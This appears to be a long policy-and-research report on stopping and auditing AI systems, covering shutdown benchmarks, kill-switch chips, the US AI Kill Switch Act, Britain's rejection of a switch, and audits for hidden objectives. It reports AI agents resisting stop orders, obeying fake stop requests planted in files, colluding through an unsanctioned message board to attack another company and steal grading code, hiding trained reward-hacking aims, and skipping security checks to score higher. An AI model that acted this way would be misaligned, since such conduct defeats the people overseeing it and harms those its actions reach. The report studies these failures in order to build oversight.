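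*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design, by Martin and colleagues, for a system that tries to shut down immediately. The system would be useless if shutdown were easy, so Conitzer would put it inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed software environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability is enough to break out of it. A button between the two shuts the system down.

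For example, the developers could set up a public website and tell the system that a single visit to it will trigger a shutdown. If the system ever gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into visiting websites, it could use this ability to immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down. A system may try to avoid an ordinary tripwire, but triggering this one serves its goal. Developers can use it alongside other safety measures.

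Most of the objections come from Conitzer himself:

- The system might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off.
- Developers might overlook a dangerous ability that does not open the inner sandbox.
- When a useful system shut itself down, its owners would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and turn it back on. After a few rounds of this, the valve would no longer open in time.
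- Training might produce a system that only appears to have the goal of shutting down.
- People might come to depend on a system that had run for years, and then it might finally find a way to shut itself down.

The last of these is the reverse of Carey and Everitt's problem. An indispensable system is dangerous if people cannot switch it off without serious harm, and also if it switches itself off. The valve therefore seems better suited to experiments with new and poorly understood models than to a system that runs a hospital or a power grid.

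### How current models respond when told to stop

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, as Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) note in *ShutdownMod*. Thorstad warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. In the most comprehensive of these studies, carrying on would have harmed nobody, and clearer instructions later stopped three leading models from resisting.

Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a benchmark of 900 high-risk tasks split evenly among six categories, such as getting round a company's rules or extracting confidential instructions. An agent fails if it keeps pursuing the forbidden goal despite an explicit restriction or an order to stop. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 63%. One set of added safeguards lowered this to 58% and another to 59%.

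Li and colleagues generated the benchmark's tasks with techniques for tricking models into misbehaving, and they count it as a failure if an agent gives usable help with a forbidden request. An agent that would stop instantly when told to could therefore fail many of the tasks because it was easy to trick. On tasks that involved gathering information about a company's internal systems, for example, the failure rate was 0.93 without added safeguards and at least 0.90 with them, possibly because the agents did not recognise the activity as forbidden. The benchmark shows that the added safeguards made little difference, but not how often agents disobey a plain order to stop.

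Biyani and colleagues tested this more directly by inserting a request to stop into a record of an agent working on an ordinary programming task, then observing what the model did next. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. They gave seven models six differently worded requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for 63,000 trials in total. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of trials on all three sets, while the worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed in 11.7% of trials on one set.

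If these rates applied to the company with 1,000 agents, an order to stop all of them would leave between 8 and 36 still working. Some of the models kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish the task.

When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. They also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, whereas Fable 5 stopped for only one. An attacker can easily disable an agent that obeys anything that looks like a stop order, so a dependable off-switch has to include a way to prove who is using it.

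Biyani and colleagues test only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request, so a system that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals their users had given them, and a model that had acquired its own goal in training might resist more.

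## Who can stop an AI system in an emergency, and how

If an AI system does not stop when asked, people can still cut it off from the accounts, computers and electricity it needs. This works regardless of the system's goals, provided somebody knows where it is running, has the power to stop it there and decides to do so in time.

Unlike a factory, which can have one switch that stops every machine, AI systems have no single switch because they run on many machines and use many other services. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as saying that such a switch for AI is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". People can still intervene at several levels.

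### Where people can intervene

Suppose an agent at an accountancy firm starts to send clients' money to the wrong accounts. The firm can act most quickly by ending the agent's session, which is a single run of the program. If the agent has already started a second agent elsewhere, the firm can revoke the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that both agents use to reach the bank. If this is happening at hundreds of firms, the developer can stop the model on its own servers.

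Whether this is enough depends largely on who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

| Level | What stops | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session | One agent | The agent has started other agents or left scheduled tasks on another machine |
| Credentials | Everything the agents do through those accounts, although the model keeps running | The agents have obtained other credentials, or a service accepts the old ones until they expire |
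| Servers | Every agent that uses the developer's copy of the model | Somebody else has a copy, or the developer has published the weights |
| Data centre | Everything in the building, including unrelated work | Copies run in other buildings or countries, or a hospital or bank cannot do without the building |
| Chips | Every chip that needs a regular signal to keep running, once the signal ends | Copies run on chips without this feature, or somebody forges the signal |

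Each level reaches more copies than the one before, but also interrupts more harmless work. No level undoes what the agents have already done, and any malicious code they have sent out can keep spreading without them.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one is almost impossible. He believes local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. That is reasonable as long as the system stays on computers that its operator knows about. For worse cases, Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down a rogue system and disrupt it. These agents would need permission to break into other people's computers, so somebody would also need a reliable way to stop them.

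### Chips that need permission to run

An ordinary stop signal could fail to arrive because the AI system blocks it or a cable is damaged. Nitzberg suggests a keep-alive signal instead. Every chip in a data centre would have to receive a message from the authorities each minute or stop working, so blocking the messages would shut the system down.

The chip would need to verify that the message was genuine and new. It could send out a random number, which the authority would return with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Because the number would change every minute, nobody could reuse an old reply.

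A keep-alive signal makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each message had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting lost, a chip that stopped after a single missing message would stop about 53 times a year. A chip that waited for three missing messages in a row would almost never stop by accident if the losses were independent, and a real shutdown would take only about two minutes longer. But a network fault can easily last more than three minutes, so data centres would also need backup connections.

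Whoever holds the secret key has a great deal of power. A thief who copied it could keep a dangerous system running, and an attacker who knocked the authority offline could stop every data centre that relied on it. Splitting the key would make it harder to steal. If five officials each held a part and any three parts were enough to send the signal, a thief would have to steal three. Any three officials could also stop the chips by refusing to take part.

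Chips that companies already own would not have this feature. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, and every new chip had it, an eighth of the stock would still lack it after three years. That may be plenty to run one dangerous model. The proposal would therefore do more to stop very large operations than to stop every copy of a model.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI did not need special chips to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because it was running them itself. They still broke in before anyone stopped them. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes, five agents built on the work of others on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's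 settings and retrieve private grading code.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

When an alarm goes off at OpenAI, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alarm is real. Previously, such uncertainty at the start of an incident would have been a reason to keep watching.

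Suppose responders get 100 alarms, two of them real, and can show within half an hour that 90 of the others are false. If they pause the system for the remaining ten, they will catch both real incidents but pause needlessly eight times. Waiting for proof that something was wrong would avoid the needless pauses, but they might miss both incidents.

Agents can do a lot in half an hour. If 700 agents each took 100 actions an hour, they would take 35,000 actions before the deadline. A stricter rule would immediately pause any activity that reached outside the company and leave the 30 minutes for deciding whether to resume it. The countdown starts only when there is an alarm, so the procedure would not stop an unnoticed attack.

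### The June 2026 withdrawal

The month before, the American government had shown that it could get a leading model withdrawn without a special switch. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government feared that people could turn the models into weapons, as the law firm WBD explains in *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*.

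The order worked because one company served the models from computers it controlled, and the company obeyed. Those are about the easiest conditions such an order could face. The same order would have achieved little against a model whose weights were already on thousands of other people's machines.

It also had drawbacks for people who had no say in it. WBD notes that the withdrawal cut off British users without warning. In July a committee of MPs warned that British scientists could lose access to AI and other key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). A laboratory that relied on one of these models would have needed a substitute for 19 days, without knowing on 12 June how long the interruption would last.

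### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, want to give the government a power designed for such emergencies. The US House of Representatives records their bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. The text that Lieu published of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days earlier, covers a company that meets three conditions:

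- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at current American cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system.
- It offers that system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

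The government could give orders after any of four kinds of incident:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

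The Secretary could order the company to take measures proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to tell users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would give investigators evidence and allow the company to restart the model later. The government would then check compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary, and report to Congress.

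A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so if an order would halve its revenue, paying the maximum fine would be cheaper than obeying. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law.

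According to Hall, the bill was still in committee as of mid-September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down.

### Would it have helped in June or July?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's use of an export law as awkward and says the bill addresses the problems caused by both of the summer's incidents. But the bill's published text might not have authorised an order in either case.

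In June, the worry was what the models could do in the wrong hands. Under the bill, the Secretary could give an order only after determining that an incident had occurred, and the list of incidents does not include a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used. Three of the four kinds of incident require no death or damage, so a system caught hiding from its monitor could trigger an order before it had caused any harm. But against a model that was merely very good at hacking, the government would still have had to use export law or something like it.

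The agents were taking part in an evaluation in July, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, but does not define the other kinds of testing. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The government could reply that an attack on another company is outside any test, even if it began during one. This reading seems more sensible, but a company could contest it in the middle of an emergency.

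The exclusion makes sense because developers who had to report every failure they deliberately provoked would have a reason to provoke fewer. Congress could avoid that problem and still remove most of the ambiguity by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The bill also may not cover models that a company keeps for itself. A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research would not be covered, because it would not be offering the model to anyone. A company with a popular public product would be covered because of that product, but it is less clear whether its duties would extend to its unreleased models. One part of the bill refers to any covered system "of such covered entity", while the definition of a covered company ties each condition to the same system. This matters because a model may help build its successor for months before anyone outside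 the company can use it.

The cost threshold could also miss capable models. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2 and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them might therefore fall below the threshold, depending on whether the experiments that led to a model count towards its cost. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, even as better algorithms reduced the number needed to train a dangerous model.

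The Secretary could fix some of this, since the bill requires a review, within 90 days and then every year, of who and what is covered. The review would have to consider a model's abilities and how its developer makes the weights available. But whatever the rules cover, an order to one company cannot stop copies that belong to others. If a model gains access to its own weights, the government may order the company to shut it down, but by then a copy may be running somewhere the company cannot reach.

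The government might also hear about an incident too late. Companies would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it, and in that time 1,000 agents each taking 100 actions an hour would take 36 million actions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a similar problem in Europe in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that intermittent monitoring does not equip regulators to intervene in agents' actions, and that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's central AI Office could delay action further. A shutdown power would be much more useful to a regulator that received alarms as they happened.

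### Why Britain said no

MPs had considered a different design in June. Hansard's record of the Commons debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), includes a proposed clause that would let ministers acquire "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. A minister could use these powers before a catastrophe occurred, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

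The British clause was also more practical than the American bill in some respects. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure channels to the government and hold regular exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat. Ministers would have to explain their actions to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel certain enforcement measures or order compensation. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Exercises are a good way to test a company's policies.

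But the clause would probably also fail to cover a model that a company used only internally, because it applied to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services.

By September, members of the House of Lords were also calling for an emergency power, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office explained that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*.

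A British minister cannot switch off a server in Virginia or recall weights that people have downloaded. That is a weaker reason to refuse a narrower power to shut down data centres in Britain, which could help if an attack came from one of them. The best argument against this power is probably that serious attacks would often come from abroad, while a shutdown at home would certainly disrupt British hospitals and businesses. The strength of that argument depends on how many AI systems run in Britain and how many essential services have a backup.

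Many of the models that British people use run abroad, so Britain cannot stop them. The June withdrawal showed that it cannot be sure of keeping access to them either. A kill switch would not solve this second problem, and Kelly's article calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology.

The government has not ruled out other measures. Days before it rejected the kill switch, it declined to support a ban on superintelligence but was "exploring" narrower action on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If Britain wants to uphold that principle in an emergency, someone will need the authority to act on it.

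### Reasons not to use a switch

Vermeer mainly doubts that the people holding a shutdown switch would use it. Even where a switch is trivial to build, he told Hall, "the incentives are just not aligned," because a shutdown has operational costs and helps competitors.

Suppose a pause would cost a company £5 million, and letting a real attack continue would do £1 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay a tenth. Pausing saves the company money only if the chance that the alarm is real is more than 5%, but it benefits society as a whole if that chance is more than 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, the company has a reason to let the system run, while everyone else has a reason to want it stopped. Early in an incident, when a pause would do the most good, the evidence may well be too weak to put the chance above 5%.

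Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, argues in the sponsors' press release that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that companies able to shut down their AI agents will win customers. He may be right, but the prospect of winning customers gives a company very little reason to use a shutdown switch once it has one. A company that trusts its switch may also deploy AI in places where a shutdown would be much more expensive, and then hesitate to use the switch in an emergency.

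Governments can have less reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown when it affects users in other countries. The American officials who withdrew Anthropic's models, for example, did not have to answer to the British users who lost them. A government could also threaten to shut down a company for political reasons. Strict conditions for using this power and quick appeals would help prevent abuse, but strict conditions would also slow the response to a real emergency, and suspending an order during an appeal would give a dangerous system more time to operate. Under the American bill, a wrongful shutdown could last at least several days.

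A tested backup makes a justified shutdown less disruptive, as in the earlier hospital example, and so reduces the pressure on the supplier to keep the system running. Higher liability would also help. If the company in the example had to pay for half of the damage, it would save money by pausing the system at a 1% chance of a real attack.

Another remedy is to require a decision to continue, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does. A keep-alive signal could work the same way if officials had to renew it themselves, say once a day. If a computer renewed it automatically, someone would still have to decide to end it and would face the same reasons to wait. But after 500 uneventful days, officials will probably renew the signal without checking carefully.

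## Can auditors check what they do not fully understand?

Forcing officials to decide whether an AI system keeps running does little good if they have no reliable evidence about it. Auditors can supply some of that evidence, sometimes without understanding the system. A bank's auditors, for example, can match payments to invoices without knowing how the bank's traders choose their trades. Auditors of an AI system can examine four things.

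| What auditors examine | What they can establish about a system more capable than they are | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records of its actions | What it did through the channels that the log covers | Actions elsewhere, and harm in actions too intricate to judge |
| Its internal workings | Whether signs they know how to read appear while it works | Anything their instruments do not pick up |
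| Its behaviour in tests | That it can do something, if it does it in the test | What it would do in situations they did not think of |
| The developer's conduct | Whether the company followed its own procedures and reported the results accurately | Whether those procedures are good enough |

If a model breaks into a computer during a test, auditors know that it can. They learn less from a thousand harmless answers, because the next one could still be harmful and because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

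Auditors can detect changes to a log without understanding its contents. The logging software gives each entry a fingerprint, a number computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If somebody later alters entry 500 of 10,000, every fingerprint from there on changes, and an auditor who kept a copy of the last fingerprint will notice. But an unaltered log may still be incomplete, because it could omit messages sent through an unapproved channel, such as the board OpenAI's agents used in July. An entry is also of little use if nobody can tell which agent made it. In their write-up of the Singapore meeting's guidance, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list both traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents.

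### When checking is easier than doing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a couple of minutes by making sure each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. The person checking doesn't need to know how the solver did it or be good at sudoku.

Machine-checked proof takes this much further. The author writes a proof in a formal language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called a kernel checks each step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote such a proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish it, but nobody has to read it to know that it is valid.

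The kernel also means that auditors don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how two AI systems wrote proofs about cryptographic software and the kernel of the proof language Lean checked every one. If an AI prover makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the kernel should reject the proof. A very capable system might look for a bug in the kernel, but a kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and people can run the same proof through a second checker.

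People still have to decide what to prove. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a division of labour in which people review the formal statement of what the software should do, AI agents write the proofs, and ordinary software checks them. SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows, so this approach is already being used outside the laboratory.

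### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Anthropic and the company Theorem have used this method on a much larger scale. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 software libraries.

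Claude proved that for 239 entry points, where the tests feed in data, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks, whereas experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Claude also found bugs, some of which it had to fix before it could complete the proof.

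According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), however, the guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V chip. A version compiled for another kind of chip would need its own proof. The proofs also do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, an image-decoding library could return the wrong picture every time without crashing.

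Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. A customer who buys a "verified" library probably doesn't know which parts the proofs leave out. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs, a rival. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

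Specifications also take people time to write and review. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes writing one specification for a whole class of tasks. In translation, for instance, one rule can cover every case by requiring the new version to match the old one. If reviewing a separate specification for each program took ten hours, 1,000 programs would take 10,000 hours. A shared rule might take 100 hours to get right and then cover any number of programs. Human review time would then no longer limit how many programs could be checked, provided the tasks were similar enough to share a rule.

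No comparable rule exists for a language model's honesty or good intentions. Proof therefore works better for the software around a model, such as the layer that blocks forbidden payments, than for the model itself. The containment proof discussed earlier does not rule out proofs about a particular control layer.

### Correct but not understood

Mathematicians and computer scientists are already dealing with proofs that might not be understood by anyone involved. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author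 explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

The video tests whether the author understands the theorem, not whether the theorem is true. Auditors will often be in a similar position, where they may know for certain that a system has some property without knowing why. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, which makes proofs more necessary. But a proof only guarantees what its specification states. A valid proof that payment software never sends more than £10,000 at once would not rule out the earlier trick of splitting a large sum into smaller payments. To notice that problem, somebody has to understand what the limit is for.

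### Finding a hidden objective

If a model conceals an aim, auditors have no specification to check it against and have to investigate. Researchers can test how well auditors do this by hiding an aim in a model themselves, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers in training, even by exploiting the software's errors, and then trained the model to keep this aim secret. Four teams who did not know the aim tried to find it.

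"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" tested whether four teams could find an objective that had been deliberately trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Four teams are too few to show how much of the difference was due to access, but training data gives auditors evidence that does not depend on the model's answers.

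Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, which can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or excessive deference to users. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

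| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts that the model continued outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose first words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
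| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools took the model out of the role in which it had learned to hide its behaviour. One model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

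Tools that examine a model's internal activity did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession. The change meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

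For the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. When an audit this weak finds nothing, that is little evidence that the model has no hidden aim. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 22% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 8%. If it finds 58%, the probability falls to about 4.5%.

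The investigator was also a newer model than the ones it examined, so the experiment does not show how an auditor would do against a more capable system. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. But they used a small model as the investigator, and a better one might use the same tools more effectively. The small model never tried the basic version of text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

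### Reading a model from the inside

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one of its newer tools, a "lens" that translates a model's activity partway through a computation into the concepts it represents. If someone asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens might show "spider" even though the model writes only "eight". An improved version discards the kinds of activity that give poor readings and shows these intermediate steps more reliably. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this work as preliminary.

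For years the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand models completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has now largely turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows that Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025. Two leading teams no longer treat complete understanding as their main goal, so auditors should not plan on having it soon.

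Lindsey argues that auditors urgently need tools that read models' internal activity, because written reasoning, the most convenient evidence overseers have relied on, is getting worse as models become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

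These tools may be most useful after something has gone wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues found that testing a hypothesis about a model is much easier than thinking of the right one. After an incident, investigators already know what the model did and when, so they know where to look. Anthropic's team has worked extensively on such investigations since Claude models took part in cyberattacks on real systems. These investigations come too late to prevent the incident itself, but they may prevent later ones.

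Developers can also spoil an audit without meaning to. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model on cases similar to a test for misconduct improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. The training made the test worse at detecting misconduct and hardly made the model safer. Auditors therefore need tests that the developer has not seen, and have to replace any test the developer has seen.

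### A certificate covers one version

Suppose an audit takes six weeks and a developer updates its model every week. When the auditors sign the certificate, customers are using a version six updates newer than the one they audited. If the updates are small, most of the findings may still apply, but nobody knows which ones.

Self-improvement makes auditing harder because the process that produces and approves updates can itself change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that such changes can invalidate earlier verification. If a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the criteria changed. If it can revise the procedures for auditing updates or rolling them back, one bad update can make later bad updates harder to catch.

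Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how a flaw can survive. An AI system was improving a second agent and could also change how it did so. The researchers gave it some tasks with websites whose security certificates nobody had vouched for. To do better on these tasks, the system told the agent to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. An auditor who looked only at the newest version's scores would have seen the agent improving.

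Auditors can certify the update process as well as the model, and require a new audit whenever that process changes. The system would have to be unable to change the tests or override a decision to reject an update. Pu and colleagues find that researchers studying self-improving systems have paid more attention to gains in ability than to whether the limits on a system hold and people can still intervene, so there is little evidence yet on how well this would work.

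A certificate is also useless if the company runs a different model from the one the auditors examined. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for detecting this. The provider commits to a particular model and can then prove that this model produced a given response. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a response came from the certified model, though the proof does not show whether the model is safe.

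The method still has a high computational overhead, which *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts at 70 to 95 times. But auditors do not need a proof of every response. If a proof takes 80 times as much computation as the response, proving one response in 1,000 adds only 8% to the total. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its responses, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it, as long as the provider could not tell in advance which responses the auditors would choose.

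### Who audits the developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

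The European Commission can act without a company's agreement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have the least power over models still in development.

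Outsiders can learn a lot about a company's AI work when the company cooperates. METR, for example, was able to estimate from its work at Anthropic that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. But the company can still withhold evidence from everyone else, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the published report. A second auditor or a government agency could read the full version and say publicly whether the redacted parts support the conclusion.

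Outsiders could also interpret an audit more easily if they knew how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. A regulator could then accept a basic audit for a less capable model but require the highest level before a company lets a model help build its successor.

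Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developers they audit choose and pay them. Suppose an auditor earns £2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. Failing the developer's model could cost the auditor £20 million. If passing a dangerous model carries a 5% chance of a scandal that costs the auditor £100 million, the expected loss is £5 million, so the auditor is financially better off passing it. A regulator could remove this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

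Auditors' competence may be harder to secure than their independence. Few people understand the most capable models well, and many of those people work for the developers. The Next Web reported in October that the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Amodei's November plan, however, calls for licensed outsiders or government agencies. Licensing could keep out plainly unqualified evaluators, but it would not make the others as capable as the systems they examine.

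Auditors will probably turn to AI for help, as developers already do. Bengio and colleagues warn that when AI oversees AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system. An auditor who uses the developer's own model to examine that model's successor also depends on the developer for the tool. Formal proofs have an advantage here over every other kind of audit evidence. Anthropic is publishing some of its October proofs, and anyone with the right software can check them without trusting Anthropic, Claude or an auditor.

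## Can an AI's freedom to act be kept limited?

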